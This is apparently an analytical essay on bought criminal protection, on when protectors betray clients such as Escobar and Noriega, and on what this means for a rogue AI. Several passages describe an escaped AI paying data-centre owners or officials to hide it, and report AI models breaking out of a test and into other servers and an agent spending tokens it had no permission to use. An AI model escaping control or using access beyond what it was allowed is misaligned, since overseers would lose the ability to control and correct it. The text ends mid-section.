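# When Bought Protection Fails: Protectors Who Sell Out Their Clients, and What This Means for a Rogue AI

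## What is bought protection, and how is a client betrayed?

Bought protection is an arrangement in which someone pursued by the law or by violent rivals pays another party for safety. The buyer, or client, may be a single fugitive, a trafficking organisation or a gang that runs online frauds. The seller, or protector, is a person, an armed group or a government, and often sells inaction, such as not serving a warrant. Clients pay in cash, a share of their profits or services, such as information about the protector's enemies. Some arrangements last for decades, while others end with the client in prison or dead because the protector gave him up. Betrayal here means any act by which a protector ends the shelter to the client's harm.

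Protectors sell different things depending on what they control. A corrupt official sells the powers of an office. In Mexico, under the party that ruled for most of the twentieth century, drug traffickers bought licences to operate from local politicians and police. A militia sells the use of the ground it holds. It can rent a walled compound near a border to a fraud gang and keep out the police of both countries. A government sells its sovereignty when it lets a foreign financier settle and invest while leaving requests for his extradition unanswered.

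*Drugs, Violence, and State-Sponsored Protection Rackets in Mexico and Colombia* (Snyder and Durán Martínez, 2009) defines a state-sponsored protection racket as an informal institution through which public officials refrain from enforcing the law against a criminal organisation, or enforce it selectively against that organisation's rivals, in exchange for a share of the profits. The officials therefore protect the client from both the state and its competitors. Besides money, they may expect the client to report on other traffickers, limit its violence when they need quiet, and help control petty criminals.

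Officials can sell protection only if they could also enforce the law. Nobody pays a state to refrain from something it is too weak to do, and Snyder and Durán Martínez exclude places where criminals go free because the state is absent. The same power that makes an official worth paying also lets the official arrest the client later.

Mexican traffickers could hardly have missed this, since arrests were part of the system. In an older account by the political scientist Peter Lupsha, which Snyder and Durán Martínez quote, protected traffickers gave the police information on competitors, especially those who trafficked without permission. The police used it for prosecutions, which earned them praise and promotions and gave the United States statistics. A protector in such a racket was already turning in traffickers, so a paying client was safe only as long as the protector chose to turn in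 others instead.

### Why the deal lasts only while it pays

A client whose protector takes the money and calls the police anyway cannot sue. *Corrupt Relational Contracting* (Lambsdorff and Teksoz, 2002) compares corrupt deals with ordinary business contracts on this point. Firms rarely go to court, because a lawsuit is expensive and ruins the relationship, but they can do so as a last resort. Partners in a corrupt deal do not have that option, and they also cannot advertise for a better partner or write the terms down in any detail.

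They rely on substitutes, including kinship, friendship, repetition and reputation. Repetition offers the prospect of further profit with the same partner, while reputation affects profit with other partners who might hear of a betrayal. One side can also give the other something valuable in advance, which economists call a hostage, to keep if the deal fails. But Lambsdorff and Teksoz point out that a hostage tempts whoever holds it to cheat. An official who demands part of the bribe up front ensures that the briber will not back out, but also gives himself a reason to do nothing further.

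The general name for this kind of bargain is a self-enforcing agreement. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, describes it as one that lasts only as long as each party believes it will be better off continuing than stopping. No outsider decides whether someone has broken the terms, and the injured party's only remedy is to end the relationship. Each side therefore weighs what it would gain by cheating against the future benefits it would lose once the other side found out and left.

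That remedy is almost useless to a client in hiding. A shopkeeper cheated by a supplier can buy from someone else the next month, but a fugitive whose protector has led the police to him is caught before he can withhold a payment. The main restraints on the protector are the loss of that client's future payments and whatever other clients might conclude from the betrayal.

The restraint weakens when protectors expect to lose their posts soon, because they have less reason to protect future payments. From the mid-1980s, the Mexican government tried to fight corruption in federal law enforcement by abolishing offices, moving personnel around, and firing whole units, including the Federal Security Directorate, which had itself taken part in trafficking. According to the political scientists Snyder and Durán Martínez, officials who expected to lose their posts soon stopped maintaining long-term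 arrangements and took as much as they could from single transactions. They use this to explain why drug violence later rose, but concede that the Mexican data from the 1990s are too patchy for a firm test of that larger claim. The narrower point about incentives does not depend on the murder figures.

Shared guilt can keep partners to a deal for a while, because each knows enough to ruin the other. It eventually failed to do so in a case from Potsdam, in eastern Germany. In the early 1990s a bank director wanted a building site that the city owned, and he played tennis with the city official in charge of construction. The bank got its permit before the ordinary procedure had ended, and the official got an option to buy a mansion well below the market price. Then the bank's senior management declared the option void. Years later, as Lambsdorff and Teksoz tell it, two friends of the official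 accused the director of demanding personal payments for loans, and produced tapes. The director responded by revealing the old deal. He went to prison for 30 months, and the official lost his post.

Mutual exposure also fails when one partner has nothing left to lose. After his arrest, Vladimiro Montesinos, the former intelligence chief of Peru, reportedly demanded 700,000 dollars from an electoral official in exchange for silence about a vote-rigging scandal. The official's lawyer made the threat public, and nobody paid. Lambsdorff and Teksoz doubt that Montesinos would have tried this while he still held power, because exposure would then have hurt him as much as the official.

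Lambsdorff (2007) goes further and argues that corrupt people are influenced less by penalties than by their partners' opportunism and the danger of a reputation for unreliability. The claim is about corruption in general, and a fugitive facing life in prison may well weigh penalties differently. If it holds even roughly, though, a state trying to reach a protected criminal should look closely at the people he pays.

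### Four forms of betrayal

The mildest betrayal is to withdraw protection. The protector stops warning the client about police raids, sends the guards home, or tells the client to leave the country within days. The client is exposed but still free, and may find another protector. Withdrawal is also the only betrayal a protector can easily reverse, which makes it a useful threat when the two sides are haggling over the price.

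Informing means passing on what the protector knows, such as an address, a telephone number or the name the client travels under. It takes knowledge but no force, so people far below the head of the protecting group can do it. A driver or a bookkeeper may know enough. Anyone who knows enough to inform is an insider, even if he has no say over the protection. An informer can also work in secret and keep collecting the client's money until the client is arrested.

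Handing over is the physical delivery of the client to a state or an enemy. Only someone who physically controls the client or the territory he is in can do it, so the protectors who do it are typically governments and armed groups. It is hard to hide, so other clients will learn of it, and the protector damages whatever reputation he has.

A protector joins the hunt when he puts his own men, money or weapons into catching or killing the client. This goes beyond informing because he now takes risks of his own, and it usually means he has come to see the client as a danger to himself. Former protectors make effective hunters because they know where the safe houses are, having paid for some of them.

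In practice, one form of betrayal often leads to another. An official may first stop returning calls, then sell the client's address, then take part in the raid. It is still useful to distinguish the forms because they require different defences. A client can guard against a handover by staying out of any single protector's physical control, for example by moving between several, but each move adds people who know where he is and could inform on him.

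### Pressure and outbidding

Protectors turn on clients for two main reasons, pressure and outbidding. A state applies pressure so that sheltering the client harms the protector or can't last long. It imposes sanctions, issues warrants against the protector himself, threatens him or arms his enemies. Outbidding means offering the protector more for the betrayal than the client's future payments are worth.

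One way to distinguish a protector who is only under pressure from one who has a buyer is to ask how each would react if the client slipped away overnight. The first would be relieved to be rid of the source of his trouble, while the second would lose what the buyer had offered. Pressure alone would therefore probably lead many protectors to withdraw their protection and let the client move to another country. A state that wants the client as a prisoner usually has to offer something in return for delivery.

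The easiest way to outbid a client is to offer to stop putting pressure on the protector. If sanctions are hurting the protector, an offer to lift them in return for the client is a large bid. This is one reason why pressure and outbidding usually occur together, and why it can be hard to tell afterwards which one led to the betrayal. A promotion for the official who makes the arrest, or a pardon for a militia leader's own crimes, is a purer case of outbidding, though even a pardon is worth more to someone who is already wanted for arrest.

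Research on the client's side of the bargain supports the same conclusion. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006), Spanish for "silver or lead", models groups that try to influence officials with both bribes and the threat of punishment. In the model in *Bribes and bullets* (Lessing, 2017), threats are part of bargaining over the bribe, contrary to the common view that criminals either corrupt the state or fight it. When the state cracks down, officials can demand larger bribes, and cartels use violence to push the price back down. They do so where corruption is rampant and the state punishes violent cartels little more than quiet ones. Lessing contrasts Mexico's drug war, fought "without distinctions" between cartels, with Brazil, where making repression depend on the cartels' conduct moved them towards nonviolent strategies.

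These models concern traffickers and the officials they corrupt, and neither is a theory of betrayal. But a state that wants a fugitive faces the same kind of protector and has the same two instruments. Lessing's result also suggests how using one could strengthen the other. If a crackdown raises the price of protection, the client nears the limit of what he can pay just when the state is most willing to pay for him. His remaining defense is often violence, or the threat of it, against a protector who sells him out. That can preserve the deal for some time, but it can also persuade the protector that he would be safer with the client dead.

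### Where AI comes in

A buyer of protection could also be a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that runs outside the control of its developer or any authorised operator and acts to stay that way. Journalists and researchers often use "rogue" more loosely. In Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*, Rowan Howard-Jones, who co-wrote a report on misbehaving AI agents on a Tencent cloud platform, roughly defines rogue behaviour as an agent acting outside the bounds of its task. An agent can do that while running on its operator's own servers, where the operator can switch it off, and such an agent has no use for a protector.

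An escaped AI system would be in a different position. At the core of an AI model is a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run a copy. A large model needs a lot of specialised hardware, which has an owner, draws power and needs maintenance, so somebody may wonder what it is doing. An escaped system might break into machines and hope that nobody noticed. It might also pay the owner of a data centre to house it, or a technician or an official to ignore it, using money it had earned or stolen. Or it could offer them work, such as programming, in exchange. It would then be a client in the full sense, and the people protecting it could betray it.

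No public report up to late November 2026 describes an AI that has bought such protection. AI systems have, however, left the environments meant to contain them. In the most prominent case, Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* that OpenAI models got out of an isolated test in July 2026 and broke into another company's servers. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that breaking in and breaking out have already happened, while full escape remains hypothetical, though perhaps nearby. The closest case to an AI with its own money appears in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, in which an agent spent cryptocurrency test tokens from an account it had no permission to use. The tokens had no value outside testing, and they went towards a network fee, not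 to anyone sheltering the agent.

The evidence on how protectors behave therefore has to come from human clients, and most of it comes from three cases. Pablo Escobar led the Medellín cocaine cartel in Colombia, and former associates joined the hunt that ended with his death in 1993. Manuel Noriega, the military ruler of Panama, was a paid contact of American intelligence for years before the United States indicted him and then invaded his country to seize him. The crime families of Kokang, a district of Myanmar on the Chinese border, grew rich on online fraud under the protection of Myanmar's army, until Myanmar's authorities handed leading members to China in 2023 and 2024. In each case, a party that had once found the client useful helped to bring about the client's downfall. The question is when a protector gains more by giving up a client than by keeping it, and whether protectors would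 sell out a rogue AI once somebody had discovered it.

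## When does selling a client pay more than keeping it?

Snyder and Durán Martínez work out what protection should cost as part of their theory of why some drug markets are peaceful. They begin with one official who can shut down one trafficking organisation. E, the enforcement reward, is everything the official would gain by doing so. They have in mind praise and a promotion, which he can collect only once because he then has no one left to shut down. The reasoning is the same if E also includes a bounty, a pardon or relief from sanctions.

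The traffickers know that E is the official's only alternative to their money. They have to offer slightly more than E and have no reason to offer much more, so the price of protection is E + 1, where the 1 stands for the smallest extra sum that would persuade him. If the official values his promotion at $5m, protection costs slightly more than $5m, even if the business earns a hundred times as much.

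An official who receives E + 1 gains only slightly more by keeping the client than by turning him in. If the reward rises a little, or sheltering the client becomes a little more troublesome, he does better by selling. A client who bargains the price down to the minimum therefore gets the protection that is easiest to outbid.

### Rival clients and the commitment problem

The official's position improves when a second organisation operates in his district. He can threaten to close whichever one pays less and still have an income from the other. Each organisation's payment now depends on how much it would lose by closing and how much it expects its rival to bid. If one would lose $30m and the other $20m, the bidding can climb to $20m before the one with less to lose drops out, and a promotion worth $5m no longer affects the price.

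A protector may earn more from two competing clients than from one that has the whole market to itself. The single organisation would earn more than the two combined, but Snyder and Durán Martínez argue that he would get a smaller share of it. His threat to close his only client is weak, because he would be ending his own income. Having too many clients is also a problem, since he has to check that each one is paying its full share, and fierce competition reduces the profits he lives on. Snyder and Durán Martínez do not specify an ideal number.

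An organisation would pay a premium for protection that none of its rivals could buy, but according to Snyder and Durán Martínez, neither side can credibly promise to keep such a bargain. Once the official has destroyed the rivals, his only alternative is to earn E again, so the client can cut the payment from the premium to E + 1. The official can foresee this, so he leaves the rivals in business. The client would have to pay first and then trust the official to attack organisations that would also like to pay him.

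But a protector can collect rewards for arresting some traffickers while taking benefits from another. General Jesús Gutiérrez Rebollo, who commanded a military region in western Mexico, captured Héctor "El Güero" Palma, one of the country's most wanted traffickers, in 1995, and several others before and after. The Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, reports that these captures helped him become Mexico's drug czar, with the American ambassador's approval. All the captured men belonged to rivals of the Juárez cartel. After the general's own arrest, it emerged that he had never acted against the local organisation of the cartel's leader, Amado Carrillo, and had been living in a luxury apartment provided by Carrillo's alleged right-hand man.

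### Why short terms of office break the deal

From the 1940s until the late 1980s, the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) dominated national and state politics in Mexico. Traffickers could deal with one hierarchy and expect its promises to hold across the country. Officials with long careers also learned the smuggling routes and which colleagues sold protection, which made the protection they themselves sold more useful.

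The arrangement broke down over several years. In 1989 an opposition party won the governorship of Baja California, on the American border, and opposition parties later won other states. *Why Did Drug Cartels Go to War in Mexico?* (Trejo and Ley, 2017) argues that this rotation of parties undermined the cartels' informal protection networks, and that the cartels then built private militias to defend themselves. *Fighting Turf Wars* (Trejo and Ley, 2020), which draws on interviews in six states, traces the breakdown to new governors who removed senior and mid-level officials from the state prosecutors' offices and the state police. Once removed, these officials no longer had the authority to protect the traffickers who had paid them for years.

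Firings and transfers shortened federal careers, and a 1996 reform increased the number of officials whom traffickers had to pay. Until then, the federal attorney general's office had divided its field offices into northern, central and southern zones, which roughly matched the territories of the main cartels. The reform created three new prosecution offices, each in charge of states scattered around the country, and gave local officials more independence. Traffickers then had more trouble finding out who could guarantee a shipment's passage. The Gulf cartel formed its first paramilitary group the following year. Mexico abandoned the scheme in 2002, partly because the scattered territories made coordination difficult.

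Snyder and Durán Martínez find tentative support for this account in the murder statistics. Neighbouring states had similar homicide rates from 1981 to 1996, as one would expect if a single hierarchy coordinated enforcement, and the pattern disappeared in 1997. But much of the Mexican case concerns officials who lost the power to protect anyone, not officials who chose to sell a client.

Laboratory experiments come closer to that choice. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999) reports a thirty-round game played at the University of Bonn, mostly by students. In each round, one player, acting as a firm, could send money to another, acting as an official. The official could then favour the firm at a small cost to herself, or keep the money and do nothing. Abbink compared pairs that changed at random every round with fixed pairs from an earlier experiment. The average bribe was 43.7 per cent lower in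 changing pairs, and officials favoured the firm in 14.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 43.3 per cent in fixed pairs. Even officials who had received a bribe returned the favour less often than in fixed pairs.

Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found more of this opportunism among strangers in both countries. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that when officials had committed themselves to returning the favour, rotation made no difference to the share of firms that offered bribes, although officials accepted fewer of them. Firms in the other experiments may have held back from bribing partly because they feared that a stranger would cheat them. The players in Bonn earned only about 36 marks each on average, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how an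 official would treat a drug lord. The direction of the effect is what one would expect if the prospect of future dealings keeps both sides to the bargain.

### Monthly payments against a single reward

Snyder and Durán Martínez compare a single payment with a single reward. Many clients pay repeatedly, so the extension below covers repeated payments. It is not part of their model, and its figures are hypothetical.

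Let b be the client's monthly payment and s the protector's monthly cost of sheltering him, including guards, bribes to other officials and the damage from any sanctions. The protector's monthly profit is b − s. He values next month's profit less than this month's, partly because he would rather have money now and partly because the deal may end before then, for example if he loses his post or somebody else catches the client. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, accounts for both reasons. If d is 0.95, a dollar due next month is worth 95 cents to him now, and a dollar due the month after is worth about 90 cents.

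Let V be the value today of all the profits still to come, which is the continuation value. It consists of this month's profit plus d times the value of the same stream starting next month, so V = (b − s) + dV. Solving for V gives (b − s)/(1 − d). On the other side of the comparison is the reward E, minus the losses L that betrayal would bring, such as revenge by the client's men or the departure of other clients. The protector keeps the client while

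(b − s)/(1 − d) ≥ E − L

Suppose a client pays $1m a month and costs nothing to shelter, d is 0.95, L is zero and the reward E is $5m. Keeping him is worth $1m / (1 − 0.95), or $20m, which is four times the reward. The table shows what happens when conditions get worse.

| Change from the starting case | Value of keeping the client | Protector's choice when E is $5m |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | Keeps him |
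| d falls to 0.75 | $4m | Sells him |
| s rises to $0.8m | $4m | Sells him |
| d falls to 0.9 | $10m | Keeps him |
| s rises to $0.5m | $10m | Keeps him |
| d falls to 0.9 and s rises to $0.5m | $5m | Keeps him, but only just |

If d reflects only the risk that the deal will end, its fall from 0.95 to 0.75 cuts the number of monthly payments the protector expects from twenty to four. In the last row, the shorter horizon and the higher cost together leave him with nothing to lose by selling, though neither alone comes close to making him sell.

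Scandals can raise s abruptly. The Cali traffickers in Colombia had paid politicians and police for years when, in 1995, an investigation began into their contributions to the president's election campaign. Sheltering the traffickers became politically damaging for the people they had paid. Snyder and Durán Martínez write that public opinion and American pressure forced the government to take a tough line, and the traffickers' leaders went to jail that year.

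In every row of the table, the protector still benefits from keeping the client and would go on sheltering him if nobody offered a reward. The protector would want to get rid of him without a reward only when s is greater than b.

Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest monthly payment that keeps the client safe, s + (1 − d)(E − L). In the starting case this is $250,000, the monthly counterpart of E + 1. A client who pays $1m is paying four times the minimum, but the reward would then have to exceed $20m before the protector sold him. If d falls to 0.75, the minimum rises to $1.25m. A rich client could pay that if he noticed the change in time. He may not, because the buyer has no reason to tell him about the offer, and a protector who means to accept it will try to behave as usual.

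The inequality does not include money already paid, because the protector keeps it whatever he does next. This holds even for a client who has paid $1m a month for ten years, or $120m in total. Past payments matter only if they affect the future, for instance by convincing the protector that the client will keep paying, or by leaving records that could ruin the protector.

### When many people can collect the reward

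So far the protector has been one person. Suppose ten insiders divide the $1m monthly payment equally, and any one of them can inform on the client and collect the full $5m. The future payments are still worth $20m to the group, but each insider's share of $100,000 a month is worth only $2m to him, so each would sell. One of them collects the $5m, and the other nine lose their future payments.

With these figures the client can afford four insiders, whose shares are worth exactly $5m each. A fifth makes the arrangement unsafe. To keep all ten loyal he would have to pay each of them $250,000 a month, or $2.5m in total, while the buyer pays the reward only once. The client would usually do better to limit how many people know where he is. The Cali traffickers had more than 2,000 people on their payroll, according to Snyder and Durán Martínez. Presumably few of them knew enough to lead the police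 to a leader, and their ignorance, along with the payments, protected the leaders.

Insiders rarely receive equal shares. With d still at 0.95, a driver who earns $2,000 a month from the client has future payments worth $40,000. He may know the address as well as any minister does, and a $50,000 reward would be worth more than those payments. A government can easily afford that sum, but it takes evidence to establish whether people in his position respond to rewards.

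An insider's choice also depends on what he expects the others to do. Suppose the client pays each of the ten $250,000 a month, just enough to keep them, but each insider suspects that each of his nine colleagues has a 2 per cent chance of informing in any given month. The chance that all nine stay quiet for the month is about 83 per cent, which lowers his d from 0.95 to about 0.79. His future payments are now worth about $1.2m instead of $5m, so he would rather sell, and the others can make the same calculation.

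Their suspicion can have this effect even if it is wrong. Depositors in a bank run similarly withdraw money they would otherwise have left alone, because they expect others to withdraw theirs. The police may therefore break up a protecting group by spreading a rumour that somebody is already talking. Waiting is even more dangerous than the calculation suggests, because an insider who is too slow loses the reward and may also go to prison with the client.

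### Threats as well as bribes

A client with gunmen can also raise L, the protector's losses from betrayal. In the model by Dal Bó and colleagues, a group seeking a favour makes an official a single offer. Accepting means a loss of c, which may represent a bad conscience or the risk of detection, while refusing brings a punishment p. He accepts if the bribe is at least c − p, so each extra dollar of threatened punishment lowers the bribe needed by a dollar. Threats also allow groups that could not afford bribery alone to take part, so corruption becomes more frequent and individual bribes become smaller. An official approached by such a group ends up worse off by p whether he accepts or refuses.

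Threats can take little effort because the group has to carry them out only against those who refuse. Dal Bó and colleagues give an example from Colombia, where the FARC guerrillas told 463 of 1,098 city mayors to resign in June 2002. Two months later, 222 had resigned and two were dead.

In the monthly arithmetic, a threat counts as the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens. The protector whose d has fallen to 0.75 values keeping the client at $4m and selling him at $5m. If he sees a one-in-ten chance that betrayal will bring a harm he would pay $10m to avoid, L rises by $1m, which is just enough to make him keep the client. The client would have to pay another $250,000 every month to achieve the same with money.

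Dal Bó and colleagues assume that officials believe the threats. A protector has more reason to doubt them than an official does, because after a successful betrayal the client will be in prison or dead, and his gunmen may be looking for a new employer. A buyer can encourage that doubt by offering the protector a safe place to live.

Federal police captured Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, then Mexico's most notorious drug trafficker, in Guadalajara in April 1989. According to American officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Mexico Arrests Alleged Godfather of Drug Traffic*, he had built up his operation with protection from high Mexican officials, including a state governor. Guillermo González Calderoni, the officer in charge of the arrest, said in a 2000 interview, Frontline's *guillermo gonzalez calderoni*, that Félix Gallardo offered him $5m or $6m for his release and, when that failed,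 told him he would soon be dead. Time's *Mexico Wimp No More*, which appeared soon after the arrest, also mentions an offer of $5m.

González Calderoni said he answered the death threat with one of his own. He had recordings of Félix Gallardo ordering the murders of his own people, including his deputy's son, and could give them to the men who were supposed to take revenge. He was lowering L in the inequality by making retaliation dangerous for the client too.

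The arrest promised a reward much larger than any bribe a trafficker could have offered. According to González Calderoni, President Carlos Salinas wanted the arrest because it would help Mexico obtain American certification as a partner against drugs, followed by relief on its foreign debt. This reward went to the government, while the bribes had gone to individual officials, so those who ordered the arrest did not have to give up the income that had protected him. González Calderoni would have found it hard to accept the $5m in any case, because a dozen or so other officers were on the raid and American drug agents were involved in the search.

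The link between the arrest and the debt rests on his account, and he was an interested witness who had fled a Mexican arrest warrant. The earlier protection is better established. The Los Angeles Times' *Crackdown in Mexico* reported that members of Salinas's government admitted Félix Gallardo could not have been so successful without corrupt police. According to the Mexican news site Vocero, Félix Gallardo wrote in his prison diaries that two policemen had betrayed him, one of them his friend González Calderoni.

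### Loyalty, ideology and doubtful rewards

Some people stay loyal to a client even when selling him would pay better. In Abbink's game, a purely selfish official would never return a favour, and a firm that knew this would never pay. Yet even with a new partner in every round, officials granted the favour about one time in seven. Loyalty among relatives or old comrades is presumably much stronger. L could include the sum a protector would give up to avoid betraying a friend, but nobody can measure that sum in advance, and afterwards it is easy to choose a figure that makes any decision look rational. The inequality therefore explains a betrayal only when we have separate evidence of what the protector was earning, what he feared and what the buyer offered.

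A government may shelter a fugitive because it approves of his cause, without taking any money. Its benefit, b, is then something like prestige at home or annoying an enemy. Sanctions normally make the fugitive more expensive to keep, but here they may also raise b by making defiance more popular.

The protector may also doubt that he will ever receive the reward. If he thinks there is only an even chance, a $5m offer is worth $2.5m to him, so he does better to keep a client worth $4m. If he is secretly promised money or a pardon, he can hardly ask a court to enforce the promise, just as the client can hardly ask a court to enforce the protector's. He may also fail to catch the client. Snyder and Durán Martínez concede that a failed attempt to shut down an organisation can get an official demoted, or worse, instead of praised. It would also leave him with an angry client who is still free.

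How a state has treated people who took such risks affects what its next offer is worth. González Calderoni complained to Frontline that Mexican police who had done "the big jobs" were persecuted, punished or killed, and that nobody had defended them. He settled in Texas, where an unidentified gunman shot him dead in 2003. Whatever the motive for the killing, an official who believed his account would have wanted much more than a promotion to take such a risk.

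## How did Pablo Escobar's associates come to hunt him?

Pablo Escobar both bought and sold protection. He paid officials to leave him alone, and in Medellín his organisation brought some 300 gangs of common criminals under its control. Many of the men who later hunted him had been his partners or subordinates, and they did not make their living by hiding him. His case is therefore an awkward test of the keep-or-sell inequality, which assumes a protector who shelters a client for pay.

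### The surrender deal and the escape

By the early 1980s two organisations, one based in Medellín and one in Cali, controlled most of Colombia's cocaine exports. Escobar won a seat in Congress in 1982. Politicians who did not want a trafficker among them forced him out the next year and approved an extradition treaty with the United States that covered drug offences. According to Snyder and Durán Martínez, he responded with a campaign of terror to stop the government from using the treaty. The justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, was an early victim, in 1984. By 1990 the Medellín traffickers had killed about 500 police officers in the city, hundreds of civilians and a presidential candidate, Luis Carlos Galán.

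The campaign worked. Colombia's 1991 constitution banned extradition, and that June Escobar surrendered on the condition that he would stay in Colombia. He also obtained a very comfortable prison. The deal was a form of bought protection, with the government as protector. It kept him out of American courts and presumably out of reach of his enemies in Cali. In return, he called off most of the violence, which was a small concession because he had started it.

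According to Snyder and Durán Martínez, once the public learned how luxuriously Escobar was living, opposition grew until the government had to announce that it would move him. By then he had also ordered the killing of two of his partners, Galeano and Moncada. In the usual account, he was taxing other traffickers to pay for his war with the state and suspected the two men of holding money back. The murders are better documented than the tax, and American diplomats were treating them as fact by early 1993.

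In July 1992 Escobar escaped while the authorities were trying to transfer him to a conventional prison. The National Security Archive (2008), a research group in Washington that collects declassified documents, published the American embassy's assessment. Embassy staff thought that moving him was the right decision, "executed with unbelievable incompetence", and they called corruption "the determining factor". So while the government was withdrawing its protection, some of the people it relied on to hold him were apparently still selling him protection. A client who has paid officials at several levels of a state can lose protection at the top and still have it lower down, at least briefly.

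The escape left Escobar much worse off. He had been in prison under an agreement with the government, and now he was a fugitive wanted by two countries. American surveillance aircraft searched for him over Colombia, and the Search Bloc, a Colombian task force in Medellín, hunted him with American help. CIA analysts wrote in about April 1993 that President César Gaviria feared for his political influence and economic programme unless his forces caught Escobar soon. An official or informer who could deliver Escobar therefore had something the president badly wanted.

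### Who joined Los Pepes

Early in 1993 somebody began bombing Escobar's family in Medellín. On 1 February the embassy guessed that associates of Galeano and Moncada were taking revenge, or that "rogue policemen" were using Escobar's own methods against him. The attackers called themselves Los Pepes, from *Perseguidos por Pablo Escobar* ("People Persecuted by Pablo Escobar"). Snyder and Durán Martínez say that the Cali traffickers, together with paramilitary leaders who had previously worked with Escobar, formed the group in 1992, after his escape. Its members killed his partners, destroyed his property and passed information to the government.

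The surviving members of the Galeano and Moncada organisation, the best known of whom was Diego Fernando Murillo ("Don Berna"), had the plainest motive. They had lost their bosses and could reasonably expect to be killed next, so hunting Escobar offered both revenge and protection.

Fidel Castaño led a private army that fought left-wing guerrillas and funded itself by trafficking drugs. He and his brothers Carlos and Vicente had worked for Escobar's cartel before the relationship soured, according to Colombia Reports, and they used money from rival traffickers to finance Los Pepes. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote in a May 1994 profile that Fidel "hopes his work with Los Pepes will earn him judicial leniency".

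Castaño had a lot for the police to overlook. In March 1988, gunmen carrying a list murdered twenty trade unionists and left-wing sympathisers in the banana-growing district of Turbo. Courts later convicted men under his command, as El Espectador (2022) recounts. Police goodwill was therefore valuable to him, and the police could grant it without spending money.

The Cali cartel owed Escobar no loyalty, because it had been at war with him for years. According to the State Department, it paid for Los Pepes. Its leaders, the Rodríguez Orejuela brothers, bribed politicians and police officers instead of fighting them, and Snyder and Durán Martínez think this helped keep Cali calmer. From 1984 to 1991 the average homicide rate was 61 per 100,000 people in Cali and 219 in Medellín. In return for protection, the cartel also helped officials prosecute the Medellín traffickers. Funding the hunt for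 Escobar therefore removed a rival and pleased the officials whose favour the cartel was buying.

Informants may also have been able to sell information to private buyers. In February 1993 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported on a new group called Colombia Libre, or "Free Colombia", which said it would pay informants for news of Escobar's whereabouts. The group claimed to be non-violent and to cooperate fully with the government. The DEA did not find it very credible.

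### What the declassified documents show

The fullest account of the links between Los Pepes and the police is an August 1993 cable from the American embassy. It relied on secret sources that followed the meetings between Gaviria and his security chiefs. The National Security Archive thinks these were probably the CIA's sources. According to them, the director of the national police, General Miguel Antonio Gómez Padilla, said in April that he had told a senior intelligence officer to "maintain contact with Fidel Castano" to collect intelligence.

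A few days later Gaviria ordered the cooperation to stop. He told the head of police intelligence, General Luis Enrique Montenegro, to "pass the word" that Los Pepes must dissolve immediately. Embassy staff concluded from his choice of messenger that the president believed police officials were in contact with the group.

Gómez Padilla's explanation covers only the information Castaño gave the police. It would matter more if the police also gave Los Pepes information, because they would then have been helping to choose the victims. The defence minister, Rafael Pardo, worried that they were doing this. According to the cable, the chief prosecutor, Gustavo de Greiff, had "very good" evidence that key members of the Search Bloc had taken part in Los Pepes' crimes. The Archive is certain that information went both ways, but does not know for how long, or whether any American official approved.

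Late in April Los Pepes announced that they had achieved most of their objective and would disband. Escobar wrote to de Greiff that the announcement was a trick to make the government stop running television advertisements that offered a reward for information about the group. In June the embassy also suspected that the members were still attacking Escobar's associates and denying it to stay out of trouble. If the August cable is right, the government had been offering money for information about people its own police were in touch with.

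The embassy also reported that four of Escobar's top lieutenants were killed during part of March 1993, two by the security forces and two by Los Pepes. Four deaths are too few to show which group was more effective, and if the two were sharing information, either may have found men whom the other then killed. Still, in those weeks a private group killed as many of his senior men as a state with American support did. By July his family had scattered abroad. On 2 December the police found him in Medellín and shot him dead on a rooftop.

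Hugo Aguilar, one of the officers who took part in the hunt, gave an account of it in May 2026 to the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court created after Colombia's peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas. Semana's *Hugo Aguilar respondió pregunta clave sobre el apoyo al bloque de búsqueda* (2026) reports that he said the Search Bloc had received two men from Escobar's world, Carlos Castaño and Don Berna. He flatly denied that the Cali cartel had financed the unit, but said he and his colleagues presumed it had sent the informants who came from Bogotá through the state security service and charged nothing. Other informants came for DEA rewards or talked under interrogation after their capture.

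Aguilar had a personal stake in his testimony. The Supreme Court sentenced him in 2023 to 108 months in prison for aggravated conspiracy, according to Semana's *Hugo Aguilar, exgobernador de Santander, reconoció ante la JEP que recibió apoyo* (2026). He wanted the special court to take his case, and its judges had at first refused because he had told them too little, as Blu Radio's *JEP evaluará si acepta sometimiento del exgobernador Hugo Aguilar* (2026) explains. He therefore had a reason to be frank about the paramilitaries, but less reason to be frank about money, because prosecutors were investigating how his wealth had grown between 2002 and 2015. His denial also doesn't rule out the State Department's belief that Cali financed Los Pepes, which could be true even if the Search Bloc took no money.

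Much of the record remains secret. In November 1993 the CIA set up a panel to investigate whether American intelligence given to the Search Bloc had reached Los Pepes. The panel finished on 3 December, a day after Escobar's death, although the Archive's summary puts both events on the same day. It told the National Security Council that the embassy's joint task force had kept no record of what it passed to the Colombians. The panel was still trying to obtain a log kept by someone else, whose name the CIA blacked out before releasing the memo. The CIA also withheld the panel's conclusions.

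The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, sued the CIA for more records in 2006. A federal judge, Royce Lamberth, ordered a new search in August 2015. The agency would neither confirm nor deny any special activities concerning Escobar or Los Pepes, Courthouse News (2016) reported. In *Institute for Policy Studies v. United States Central Intelligence Agency*, Lamberth (2016) then decided that his order had rested on a mistake and that the CIA did not have to search its operational files. The National Security Archive (2022) said that a wider request for American records on Colombia's conflict was still pending and that most of Colombia's own intelligence archives were closed. Even Colombian prosecutors told judges at one hearing that they still knew too little about a meeting in the town of Sopetrán at which Los Pepes were formed, according to a record published by the Rama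 Judicial, the country's judiciary.

### Fear, money and pressure

A threat keeps people loyal only if they believe that loyalty will keep them safe. Escobar had his partners Galeano and Moncada killed. Even if they had cheated him, as he seems to have believed, everyone else who worked with him now had to wonder whom he would suspect next.

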